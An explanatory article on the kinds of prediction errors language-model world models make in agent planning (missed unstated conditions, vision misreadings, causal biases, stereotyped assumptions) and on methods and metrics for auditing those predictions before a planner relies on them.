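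Current language models probably don't make these particular mistakes when asked about them in words. Textbooks use the same problems to correct the belief in impetus, so the right answers appear in print many times. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics faculty and their graduate researchers checked the questions and grading in six text-only benchmarks. After corrections, frontier models were close to perfect on a broad range of well-defined problems. On one of the six, CMT-Benchmark, the corrections raised the score from 61.0 to 87.2 percent. The benchmarks don't test the curved tube problem directly, but a model at that level should solve it easily.

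The language-model errors still on record differ from human ones. People tend to misjudge motion they have rarely watched closely, and they do better in familiar settings. Language models can solve difficult problems that state every relevant condition, yet overlook a condition so obvious that nobody would mention it.

### The car wash question

In February 2026, a question of this kind spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. The company Opper AI then tested 53 models, and only five answered correctly every time.

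Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly seven open-weight models preferred "walk" to "drive" at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They compared a trip that required the car with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. A model that took account of where the car had to be would prefer driving at every distance on the first trip. But the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the need to bring the car only shifted it towards driving by a roughly constant amount. On the first trip, six models recommended walking at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly chose driving, but it only weakly preferred walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away.

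A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that a model has considered the condition. Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday choices to test this more carefully. In each pair, a small edit removes the condition, for example by replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. They measured the difference between two probabilities:

selectivity = p(demanding action | condition applies) − p(demanding action | condition removed)

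The demanding action is the one the condition requires, such as driving. GPT-5.4 chose it 92 percent of the time when the condition applied and 31 percent of the time when it didn't, so its selectivity, the difference between the two rates, was 0.61. A model that always chose to drive would score zero. The July 2026 versions of the ten models ranged from 0.41 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.88 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Human raters scored 0.87, but this figure is somewhat inflated because the same ratings determined which pairs entered the test.

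Models most often overlooked conditions that require an object to be at the destination, as in the car wash question. They chose the demanding action in 73 percent of those cases, compared with 92 to 100 percent for other kinds of condition. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the average model chose driving only 46 percent of the time. Models applied absent conditions about equally often for every kind. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never missed a condition that applied, but it acted on absent ones in 18 percent of trials.

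The second mistake may be harder to find in a planner, because the agent never tries an action that M wrongly rules out. A builder who tests only cases where the condition applies will miss the mistake.

Prompts that fix the original question don't seem to fix the general problem. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 20 trials per prompt. The model never answered correctly when given only the question, but it was right 85 percent of the time when a prompt made it state the situation and the task first. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the same method, used alone, worked in all 100 trials on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Success fell to 0 and 30 percent when the method was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind used in real products. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried three general reasoning prompts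 on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions made it apply absent conditions more often.

As with the apple, these questions ask for an action rather than a predicted state. A planner could instead ask M where the car will be after the person walks to the car wash. I would guess that M is more likely to answer this correctly, because the question mentions the car's location and leaves out the choice that makes 50 metres seem important. The builder would still have to include the car's location in the state and require it in the goal.

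### Errors that come from vision

A robot that plans from camera images can fail because it misreads the scene, even if it would predict correctly from a written description. *Pixels to Principles* (Ballout, Jassim and Bruni, 2025) tested models on simulated videos by asking whether the events were physically possible. Some videos showed impossible events, such as a ball hanging in mid-air. On a dataset called GRASP, people had scored about 80 percent, but no model exceeded 54 percent, and guessing would give 50. The largest Qwen 2.5 VL model did much better on colours, shapes and movements in the same kind of video, scoring 99.7 percent with one way of reading its answers.

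Ballout and colleagues then trained small classifiers, called *probes*, on the internal signals of the open-weight models to see where information about plausibility was lost. For GRASP, the part that processes images did carry this information, but the language part often failed to use it. For *IntPhys 2* (2025), a harder set of videos, the probes found no useful information about plausibility in either part. The probes used signals averaged over each whole video, so they may have missed information about the order of events. The *IntPhys 2* paper reports almost random performance for most models, though Gemini 2.5 Flash did better. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have improved.

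Correct answers about videos can also be misleading. *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) gave six vision-language models separate tests of perception and prediction. The models often answered the main physics question correctly without detecting the relevant objects or motion. They also failed some questions after passing both kinds of test. Song and colleagues suggest this may happen because models rely on familiar scenes from their training data instead of the image provided. A builder can check for this by giving the model an accurate text description of the same scene. If the prediction becomes correct, the problem is probably in how the model processes the image.

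### Errors that have become rare

Frontier models now rarely give wrong answers to physics problems in text when the problem states everything that matters. The strongest models also rarely overlook an unstated condition in an everyday choice, unless the condition is about bringing an object along.

Newer models also seem less likely to predict a change when nothing happens. In 2024, GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 73.9 percent of the transitions in the text games where nothing changed. *EnvSimBench* gave seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the current state of a software tool and the code for an action. When the action failed or changed nothing, they predicted the resulting state correctly 99 to 100 percent of the time on average. The two tests are too different to compare directly, and a model that can read the code doesn't need common sense to tell that nothing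 will change.

Predicting real changes remained much harder. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the new state correctly in 22 percent of cases when one or two recorded values changed, 8.5 percent when three to six did, and 4 percent when seven or more did. The models ran without extended reasoning, and a state counted as wrong if any value was wrong. Some values, such as clock times, may have been impossible to work out from the input. Even so, a builder who tests M mainly on actions that fail or change nothing could greatly overestimate its accuracy.

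## Causal and stereotyped errors to look for

A planner also depends on M to work out what caused a result. If a robot taps a drawer's handle and the drawer then opens, M has to predict whether the drawer would have opened without the tap. A language model can get this wrong even when its prompt contains the evidence it needs. It may also assume a typical kitchen, order of events or person when the prompt describes something else.

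### Finding an effect in data that show none

Suppose a robot has tried to open a sticky drawer 200 times and tapped the handle first in half of the attempts.

| | Drawer opened | Drawer stayed shut |
|---|---|---|
| Tapped first | 40 | 60 |
| Did not tap | 40 | 60 |

Psychologists measure the evidence for a cause by its *contingency*, the difference it makes to how often the outcome occurs:

ΔP = p(outcome | cause) − p(outcome | no cause)

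Here ΔP is 0.40 − 0.40 = 0, so the log is no evidence that tapping helps. People often see a connection in such data anyway, which psychologists call an *illusion of causality*.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, tested whether language models would judge a medical treatment effective when the data showed no effect. They generated 1,000 scenarios, each a list of 20 to 100 cases recording whether a patient took a treatment and whether the patient recovered. The lists were meant to show recovery as equally likely with or without the treatment. The model, usually in the role of a hospital doctor, rated the treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). The right answer was always 0. Over ten runs per scenario, GPT-4o-mini gave an average rating of 75.7, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33.1. Gemini answered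 0 about a fifth of the time, Claude less than a twentieth and GPT-4o-mini never.

Some of the treatments were real drugs, but others had invented names or were called "Medicine Y". The models rated the made-up treatments at least as highly as the real ones, so knowledge of real drugs can't explain the result. The size of the ratings is harder to interpret. Zero is the bottom of the scale, so any variation raises the average, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may avoid extreme answers. The study also didn't include treatments that worked, so it can't show whether the models would have rated those higher.

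The form of the question seems to matter too. In an earlier version of the study, *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) asked the same three models to write news headlines about meaningless correlations. Claude claimed or suggested a cause in 17.5 percent of its headlines, Gemini in 28.9 percent and GPT-4o-mini in 35.4 percent. An earlier study of press releases written by people found a rate of 22 percent.

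A short program can calculate ΔP from the log, so the planner doesn't need a language model for this. The robot should decide at random when to tap, because if it taps only when the drawer feels stuck, a useful tap could still have a ΔP of zero.

### Assuming that one cause is enough

Suppose the agent finds a machine with two unlabelled switches. Switch A does nothing alone, but the machine starts when both switches are on. The agent hasn't tried B alone, which would show whether B is enough or the machine needs both. If M treats B as enough without this test, its rule for starting the machine may lack the precondition that A is on.

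Developmental psychologists study this kind of inference with a machine called a *blicket detector*, which lights up when certain objects are on it. Under a *disjunctive* rule, any one of these objects turns on the light, while under a *conjunctive* rule, all of them have to be on the machine.

GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, turned this into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them active. The model could put objects on the machine or take them off, one at a time, for up to 32 steps, and then had to say which were active. Each object is either active or not, and there are two possible rules, so *N* objects allow 2^(*N*+1) explanations, or 32 for four objects and 512 for eight. A program that always chose the action expected to rule out the most explanations solved every game under both rules. The language models, which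 included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did worse with eight objects than with four and tended to do worse under the conjunctive rule.

The models made errors partly because they chose poor tests. When GX-Chen and colleagues gave them the results of the program's tests, all of them did better under the conjunctive rule. But only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score, so the others also drew wrong conclusions from good evidence.

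Another experiment closely matched the example with the switches. The models first saw evidence that the machine needed two objects together. They then saw new objects. A did nothing alone, the light came on with A and C together, and nobody tried C alone. In earlier studies, four-year-olds tended to conclude that A was active too, while adults tended to think that C alone was enough. Most of the language models answered like the adults. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models picked up this preference from text written by adults, but the experiment doesn't test where it came from.

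Newer models vary widely. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar game with four objects, two of them active. The table shows how often people and models identified both the active objects and the rule.

| | Both objects needed | Either object enough |
|---|---|---|
| People choosing their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
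| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5 did better than the average person under both rules. The other five models had much more trouble with the conjunctive rule, where both objects were needed. Samiei and colleagues say that models still lag behind the best people on conjunctive rules, but they define the best people as those who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. Each model's 24 trials were six set-ups repeated four times, so small differences between models mean little.

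GX-Chen and colleagues also found a remedy. They had a language model write many possible rules as short Python functions, then choose tests that would eliminate as many rules as possible. A program discarded every rule that a result contradicted. With enough starting rules, the agent did as well under the conjunctive rule as under the disjunctive one. A simpler precaution is to check whether the agent ever runs a test that could prove its current guess wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) measures this in a version of the game where the model alternates between guessing and testing.

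### Reading the order of a story as cause

A planner may also learn about causes from a person's account of what happened. Suppose someone reports that the floor got wet because a bucket tipped over, and that the bucket tipped over because the dog ran into it. The account mentions the wet floor first, although it happened last. If M treats the first event mentioned as the cause, it may predict that drying the floor will keep the bucket upright, and the agent would then mop instead of keeping the dog out.

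*Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tests for this mistake with about 2,500 generated short stories. Each story describes a chain of events and states every causal link. Some stories put causes before effects, and others tell the same kind of chain backwards. Some of the researchers read 100 of the stories without knowing the intended chains and recovered the right order 98 percent of the time.

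GPT-4o usually answered correctly when causes came first, but did much worse on stories told backwards, especially long ones. Asking it to reason step by step or giving it worked examples made little difference. It did about as well on backward stories as on forward ones when Yamin and colleagues asked it to list the whole causal chain and took the answer directly from that list. The improvement disappeared when they gave GPT-4o both the list and the story and asked the question again. A builder could therefore have the model extract the causal links first, then plan from those links without showing it the story again.

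### Two causes of one effect

Language models do much better on some other causal problems. Suppose a room is dark, either because the bulb is dead or because the power is out. Each has a 10 percent chance of being true, independently of the other, and nothing else can make the room dark. Seeing the dark room raises the probability of a dead bulb from 10 to about 53 percent. If the agent then learns that the power is out, the probability falls back to 10 percent, because the power cut already accounts for the darkness. This is called *explaining away*. Its strength is the difference between two probabilities:

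EA = p(bulb dead | dark, power on) − p(bulb dead | dark, power out)

In this example, EA is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. A planner needs this kind of inference to decide whether to fetch a new bulb or check the fuse box. People usually explain away too little. They also tend to think that one cause makes the other more likely, even when told that the causes are independent.

*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 48 university students on problems of this form about the weather, the economy and society. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more strongly than the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro instead rated one cause as more likely when the other was present.

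A year later, *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models with the same students. The students' EA was about 0.1, and most models scored much higher. Most models also treated the causes as independent when they had no information about the effect. The prompts gave no probabilities, so no single number was correct, and the study instead measured whether the answers followed the right pattern.

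To describe those patterns, Dettki and colleagues fitted a formula to each model's answers:

p(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are 1 when a cause is present and 0 when it is absent. The values m₁ and m₂ measure how strongly each cause produces the effect, and b is the probability that the effect occurs without either cause. Most models gave the stated causes more weight, relative to unmentioned ones, than the students did. This could mislead a planner in a real house, where a room may be dark because someone has removed the lamp. But the prompts didn't say whether to consider unmentioned causes, so people and models may have interpreted the task differently.

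### Why the results can all be right

"Human-like bias" has different meanings in these studies. GX-Chen and colleagues mean a preference for explanations in which one cause is enough. Dettki and colleagues, in their 2026 study, mean weak explaining away and a failure to keep causes independent. A model can show the first bias without the other two.

The tasks also give the model different information. In the medical and device experiments, it has to infer the causes from observations. The common-effect prompts state the causes and add that either can produce the effect independently, so a model that wrongly assumes a disjunctive rule in other tasks would be correct on these prompts. The stories also state every cause, but the model has to pick them out from the narrative. The success of the extracted lists suggests that models reason better once the links are laid out. Some of the differences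 may also be due to the models' ages, since the medical and story results come from systems available in 2024.

None of these experiments measured harm to a plan. The model only had to give a rating, a list of active objects, a yes-or-no answer or a probability. In the device game it also chose actions, but only to learn how the machine worked, and it never had to use that knowledge to reach another goal. Even if M wrongly predicts that switch B is enough, the plan still works whenever A is already on. To measure the harm, researchers would have to run a planner with the wrong prediction and with the right one, then count how often its actions differed and how often it failed.

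### Usual places and usual sequences

In the earlier search for an apple, the language model favoured the fridge, then the cupboard, then the next room. Suppose that this household has its own habits, and the apple is in the next room 70 percent of the time, in the cupboard 20 percent and in the fridge 10 percent. Searching in the model's order takes 2.6 looks on average:

0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.6

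Searching in the reverse order takes 1.4. Updating the probabilities during a search helps the agent find the apple that day, but unless the agent records where the apple was, its next search will start from the same wrong guess.

Assuming the usual sequence of events can do more damage than assuming that an object is in its usual location. People normally make tea by boiling the kettle and pouring the water. If a note says that the kettle is full of descaler, the agent should empty and rinse it first. M may correctly repeat the note and still predict that the usual steps will produce a drinkable cup of tea.

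The closest evidence again comes from Yamin and colleagues, who wrote stories in which familiar causes had unusual effects. In one, a stressful job led to a lack of sleep, which made a woman happier and improved her thinking. A model asked whether the job led to happiness in the story should answer yes. GPT-4o did well on stories that matched what usually happens but poorly on stories like this one, even though the stories put causes before effects. Having the model list the causal chain and answer from it helped here too. However, the experiment tested beliefs about causes, not whether a model would follow a familiar routine when the situation called for something else.

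### Usual people

When an agent works with people, M has to predict what they will do and say. For example, a shopping assistant may plan to ask a customer for an order number. If M predicts that the customer will supply it, the plan may leave out a way to find the order by name.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated customers with real people on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. A language model normally plays the customer, following written instructions about what that person wants. The researchers had 451 people play the customer on 165 airline and retail tasks, and tested 31 language models in the same role. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

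The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people. Most of the general-purpose models made its job easier, and its success rate rose as high as 77.8 percent with some of them. The simulated customers tended to give more information at once and to complain less. A real customer might ask for help with a return "under Sarah", while a simulated one might immediately give a full name, an email address and an order number. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 percent of its messages were polite and 1 percent were short, compared with 15 and 29 percent for people.

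More capable models didn't reliably behave more like people. Telling GPT-5-mini about the differences made some of its behaviour more like that of real customers, but in a trial on 50 tasks its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The success rates may be unreliable, because τ-bench uses an automatic check to decide success, and people judged 71 percent of the conversations that failed it to be successful. But the check was the same for real and simulated customers, so it doesn't obviously explain the difference between them.

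Simulated customers may also represent some groups of people less well than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated customer. The researchers chose three tasks at each of six success rates, from 0 to 100 percent, so the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50 percent. They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer.

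At each level of difficulty, Seshadri and colleagues calculated the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with people and with simulated customers. They averaged these differences to get a calibration error, where zero means a perfect match. For White Americans who spoke Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time, and the error was 11.7 points. For Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English, it succeeded 39.4 percent of the time, and the error was 20.3 points. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the error was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians and 18.9 for Indians.

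Some of the error probably comes from how the tasks were chosen. The agent had failed the hardest tasks all five times with a simulated customer. Some of those failures may have been bad luck, so one would expect it to do better on a new attempt, and it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with people in the United States. Task selection can't easily explain the differences between groups, since everyone drew from the same 18 tasks. A builder who tested only with simulated customers would expect a success rate of about 50 percent, which is close to the result for speakers of Standard American English but about 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

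## Testing the predictions before planning on them

A builder who knows which errors are common still needs to measure how often M makes them in a particular environment. An *audit* does this by comparing M's predictions with what happens, before any plan depends on them. It makes sense to start with single actions, where the cause of a wrong prediction is easiest to find, and finish with the planner's choices.

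### Collecting transitions

An audit needs recorded transitions so that a program can check M's predictions against them. The recordings should cover the situations the planner will face, and random actions are a poor way to collect them. In the house with the apple, a random agent would mostly wander between objects and rarely reach the bin holding anything. *CASSANDRA* (2026) reports a similar problem in a game where random play often ended early in bankruptcy.

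Recordings of a skilled agent contain too few bad actions, and a planner constantly uses M to predict the results of bad actions so that it can reject them. *Mind-Studio* (2026), a system for playing Atari games, saves the game each time the planner has a choice to make. It then runs every candidate action for 8 or 16 frames in both the world model and the real game, and checks whether the player ends up on the same pixel in both. Language models that made these predictions directly were almost never right in cases with a lot of movement.

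Nobody can reset a real kitchen to an earlier state, so an agent working in one learns the outcome of only the action it takes. The builder should at least store M's prediction before the agent acts. *EvoBelief* (2026) uses a suitable record, which contains the expected outcome, the change that should be visible, any missing fact the answer depends on, and whether the action is feasible, blocked or unknown. The "unknown" option helps separate guesses from confident mistakes.

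The recordings should also include actions that fail. Without them, a model that labels every action possible would score perfectly on feasibility. *CASSANDRA* set the rate of invalid actions at 0.2 when it collected random play to learn rules from, and that rate seems a reasonable starting point for an audit too.

### Comparing predicted and actual states

The strictest common measure is *exact match*:

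exact match = transitions predicted entirely correctly / all transitions

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a prediction as correct only if both the next state and the reward match the record. When states are described in free text, a correct prediction can fail this test because it is worded differently, as when the record reads "the apple is in the bin" and M answers "the bin contains an apple". The paper therefore treats exact match as a lower bound on accuracy for one of its text games.

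Counting shared words is more lenient than requiring an exact match, but it can be worse because it can score a false prediction above a true one. Suppose the correct state is "the apple is in the bin". On a word-level F1 score, which falls with each missing or extra word, the correct paraphrase "the bin contains an apple" gets 0.55, while the contradiction "the apple is not in the bin" gets 0.92. A structured state with fixed fields avoids both problems.

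Exact match can also overstate a program's accuracy. Suppose 120 of 200 recorded actions fail or change nothing. A program that always predicts "no change" would get 60 percent of the transitions right. It would score even higher on individual facts. If an action moves one of the 450 objects in the house, copying the old state gives the correct location for the other 449, or 99.8 percent. The builder should score changed and unchanged states separately and include the "no change" program as a baseline.

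Unreadable replies need a separate count too. The planner in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) treated any reply it could not parse as a prediction that nothing would change. An audit that did the same would mark them as correct whenever the action had no effect.

Scoring each property shows where the errors are. One such measure is the *hallucinated-state rate*, which Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, define for plans whose parts each have a status such as pending, completed or failed:

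hallucinated-state rate = wrong predicted statuses / all predicted statuses

The same calculation works for other properties, such as whether the bin is open. But the error rate gives every error equal weight, and correctly copied facts that haven't changed lower it. In live runs on four sets of planning tasks, GPT-4o-mini had an error rate of 17.6 percent and succeeded at every task. Another live test on one of those sets had a similar error rate, 17.1 percent, but a success rate of 75.5 percent.

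The builder can stop unchanged facts from diluting the score by leaving them out:

change overlap = changes both predicted and recorded / changes predicted or recorded

For DROP, M would predict two changes, but the simulator would record only one of them, the empty hand, so the overlap is one out of two, or 0.5. The copying program scores zero whenever something changes. Song and Cai use a similar formula to compare a language model's predictions with those of a small trained network, but theirs checks only which items change, not their new values.

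A predicted state can be nearly correct and still break an important rule. *One Life to Learn* (2025), which builds world models out of symbolic rules, measures how many edits would turn the predicted state into the real one, and whether the model gives the real next state a higher probability than altered versions that break a rule. Predictions from one version of its model were about 11 edits from the real state on average, compared with 122 for a random model. But that version ranked the real state first 10.8 percent of the time, barely more often than the random model's 8.5 percent.

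### Error rates by action type

Suppose M gets 12 of 200 transitions wrong, an error rate of 6 percent. A different sample would have given a slightly different figure, and the *Wilson interval* estimates the range in which the true rate plausibly lies:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.06, n = 200, and z = 1.96, the 95 percent interval runs from about 3.5 to 10.2 percent. The formula assumes that the transitions are independent. If they all come from the same house, M may repeat a single mistake many times, and the real uncertainty is larger.

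Even a precise overall rate can mislead. The 12 errors might be distributed like this:

| Action | Transitions | Errors | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 90 | 0 | 0 to 4.1% |
| Pick up or open | 70 | 2 | 0.8 to 9.8% |
| Put in | 30 | 0 | 0 to 11.4% |
| Drop over an open container | 10 | 10 | 72 to 100% |
| All | 200 | 12 | 3.5 to 10.2% |

M looks fairly reliable with an overall error rate of 6 percent, but it is wrong every time the agent drops something over a container. A planner that throws things away by dropping them would fail every time. Testing more transitions in the same mix would only make the misleading 6 percent estimate more precise.

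Real results can be just as uneven. *WorldLLM* (2025) checked whether the correct next state was among a language model's three most likely predictions in a text game. Without added hypotheses about the rules, the model passed every time on transitions where the agent held one object, but never on those where the agent held two objects or grew a plant.

Rare actions need extra recordings, because a small sample with no errors is weak evidence of accuracy. The upper end of the Wilson interval for the error rate falls below 5 percent only after 73 transitions without an error. Most builders probably need to do this only for the few actions that complete a task or are hard to undo.

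### Errors that affect the plan

Some wrong predictions make no difference to what the planner does. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, studied this with 55 models of a small grid world, none of which was a language model. The agent has to pick up a key, open a door in a wall and reach a goal on the other side. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them matter for the task: the positions of the agent and the key (two numbers each), whether the agent has the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe details such as a colour and two objects that move at random.

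Forty-eight of the models used the true rules with random noise added to their predictions. The remaining seven were small neural networks trained on recorded moves. For each model, Wang and colleagues averaged the following error over ten-step rollouts:

error = Σ wⱼ (predictedⱼ − actualⱼ)²

The sum runs over the twelve numbers, and wⱼ is the weight of number j. Equal weights give the total error. The *decision-relevant prediction error* gives weight only to the six numbers that matter.

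They then compared each error with how often a planner reached the goal using the model. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that a model with a lower error always had a higher success rate, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship. It was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error. Two models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152, but the planner succeeded 97 percent of the time with the one whose errors were all in irrelevant details and only 37 percent with the one whose errors were mostly in facts the planner needed.

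Part of this result was inevitable, because the planner judged predicted states only by the relevant numbers and errors elsewhere could not affect it. If a planner instead used a language model to judge a whole written description, an irrelevant mistake might change the judgment, and the decision-relevant error would then understate the harm. The difference is still large enough to be a good reason not to choose a model by its total error.

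Averaging the decision-relevant error also has limits. Neither that average nor total error ranked the seven trained networks correctly. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues trained a network on random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but when the agent picked up the key, the network predicted a value of only 0.19 for having it. The planner needed at least 0.5 to treat the door as passable, so it never reached the goal. An audit should therefore score events like picking up the key separately.

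The builder of a household planner can apply this by listing the facts that appear in the goal or in the preconditions of later steps. For the apple, these are its location, what the hand is holding and whether the bin is open. The list has to change with the task. When Wang and colleagues made the colour show which of two goals was safe, the success rate of a model with errors in the colour fell from 97 to 82 percent. A short list is also better. Among the 48 noisy models, adding one irrelevant number weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out relevant numbers did no harm, but only because the noise was the same size in all of them.

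### Changing one rule

Ordinary transitions can't show whether M is following the environment's rules or answering from common sense, because the two usually agree. The builder can separate them with pairs of prompts that are identical except for one rule:

| | Ordinary version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | An object dropped over an open container lands inside it. | An object dropped over an open container lands beside it. |
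| State and action | The agent drops the apple over the open bin. | The agent drops the apple over the open bin. |
| Correct prediction | The apple is in the bin. | The apple is beside the bin. |

A model that ignores the rule and relies on common sense gets the ordinary version right and the changed version wrong. It would score 50 percent on the individual questions, so a pair should count as correct only if both answers are right. A third version can change an unrelated rule, such as one about the fridge door, which should leave the prediction about the apple the same. This catches models that assume any strange rule must lead to a strange answer.

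The household experiment that began with the television on and the bin, fridge and microwave open is related, but it changed the starting state rather than the rules. Nearly all the plans written in advance failed. Borro and colleagues got much better results when the model chose one action at a time, using such a plan as a guide. The table shows average success on the four tasks.

| Information available when writing the plan | Plan alone, ordinary house | Plan alone, altered house | Step by step, ordinary house | Step by step, altered house |
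|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 0% | 69% | 66% |
| List of objects | 29% | 0% | 71% | 58% |
| Objects and fixed properties | 39% | 0% | 75% | 64% |
| Objects, fixed properties and current states | 36% | 13% | 75% | 77% |

When the agent chose its actions step by step, it put the salmon in the fridge in every run in the altered house. When the plan's author knew the current states, success at throwing away the apple rose from 2 percent in the ordinary house to 54 percent in the altered one, while success at watching television fell from 100 to 62 percent.

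These results show that an agent can often recover when the house differs from the language model's predictions. They are weaker evidence about whether those predictions improved, because the simulator offered only actions that were possible at each step. If the television was already on, for instance, the simulator presumably no longer offered the option to switch it on. For an audit, the builder should test M's predictions of the next state without this filtering.

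### Longer sequences

If M predicted 94 percent of steps correctly and its errors were independent, about 54 percent of ten-step rollouts would contain no error. But errors often depend on the action. With the errors in the earlier table, every rollout that includes dropping something into a container would contain an error, and the other rollouts would be error-free more than 54 percent of the time. The builder therefore needs to test whole rollouts.

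It helps to compare the states after every step instead of waiting for the plan to fail. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini keep a written record of the state in three kinds of planning task. In 71 to 78 percent of the failed runs that had both a badly wrong record and an invalid action, the record went wrong before the first invalid action, with a median gap of two steps. These agents received new observations along the way, but a rollout gets none, so it would probably go wrong sooner.

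The test sequences should be as complex as the real task. In one puzzle from the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time when it had to track five rooms, containers and items, but never with 20 or more. Testing a model's predictions about a single cupboard may therefore reveal little about how accurate they will be for a whole house.

The *consistency ratio* measures whether action sequences chosen inside M also work outside it:

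consistency ratio = success when replayed in the real environment / success when acting there directly

If an agent succeeds at 60 of 100 tasks directly, and 54 of the action sequences it chose inside M work when replayed, the ratio is 54/60, or 0.9. The ratio can exceed 1 if practising in M leads to better choices.

The ratio leaves out how often the plans succeeded inside the world model. In one of the tests in *From Word to World*, an agent succeeded at 50 percent of tasks inside the world model and 36.6 percent on replay. It succeeded at 36.8 percent when acting directly, so the ratio was 0.99, even though the world model overstated success by 13 points. The 2026 survey by Li and colleagues defines the ratio differently, as the share of trajectories successful in the world model that also succeed in reality. By that definition, the same test would score at most 0.73. A report should therefore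 give all three success rates. It should also compare results task by task, because the averages can match even if the agent succeeds at different tasks.

### Testing the planner's choices

The last step is to count transmitted errors. At each decision point, the planner picks an action using M's predictions, then picks again from the same candidates using the outcomes from a simulator. If the two choices differ for reasons other than chance, M has transmitted an error.

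The builder should also compare complete runs with M, with the real simulator in its place, and with no world model. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* reports scores for all three in one test environment. A simple rule that never looked ahead scored 5.0, and random actions averaged 3.8. A planner that looked three steps ahead scored 7.5 with either the real environment or a world model written as code. With a language model predicting the next states, the planner looked only two steps ahead because of the cost, and it scored 0.0. Some of that failure may have come from the unreadable replies, which the planner treated as "no change", but either way the planner would have done better without the language model.

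A test that takes less effort is to ask M whether a given plan will succeed. Yang and colleagues took plans that were known to succeed, ran the first part in the real game and had the language model simulate the rest. The model had to correctly predict the final score, whether the game was over and whether the player had won. Its accuracy fell as it simulated a larger share of the plan.

Every plan in that test worked, so a model that always predicted a win would have been right about winning every time. An audit should include plans that fail, preferably ones that differ from a working plan by only one step. For the apple chore, M should accept the plan that ends in PUTIN and reject the one that ends in DROP.

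## How search can select wrong predictions or outvote them

An audit measures how often single predictions are wrong, but a search may make thousands of predictions and act on the few that look best. The plans it chooses can turn out much worse than you would expect from the audit, or somewhat better. The arithmetic examples below show why. Their numbers are invented unless they are attributed to a named study.

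### Errors along a rollout

In the text-game study, GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 59.9 percent of the transitions that changed the state. Wang and colleagues used this figure to estimate its accuracy over ten steps. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, the share of H-step rollouts without an error is p^H:

0.599^10 ≈ 0.006

0.99^10 ≈ 0.904

Fewer than 1 percent of GPT-4's ten-step rollouts would be correct at every step, compared with about 90 percent for a model that gets 99 percent of steps right. This is a projection, because the study tested only single steps.

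As in the earlier audit, errors may depend on the action rather than be independent. Up to 59.9 percent of rollouts could be error-free if the errors all fall in the same rollouts, but none would be if every rollout contains at least one error. At 99 percent accuracy, the range narrows to between 90 and 99 percent, because ten steps with a 1 percent error rate can't affect more than 10 percent of rollouts. Assuming independence therefore matters less as M becomes more accurate.

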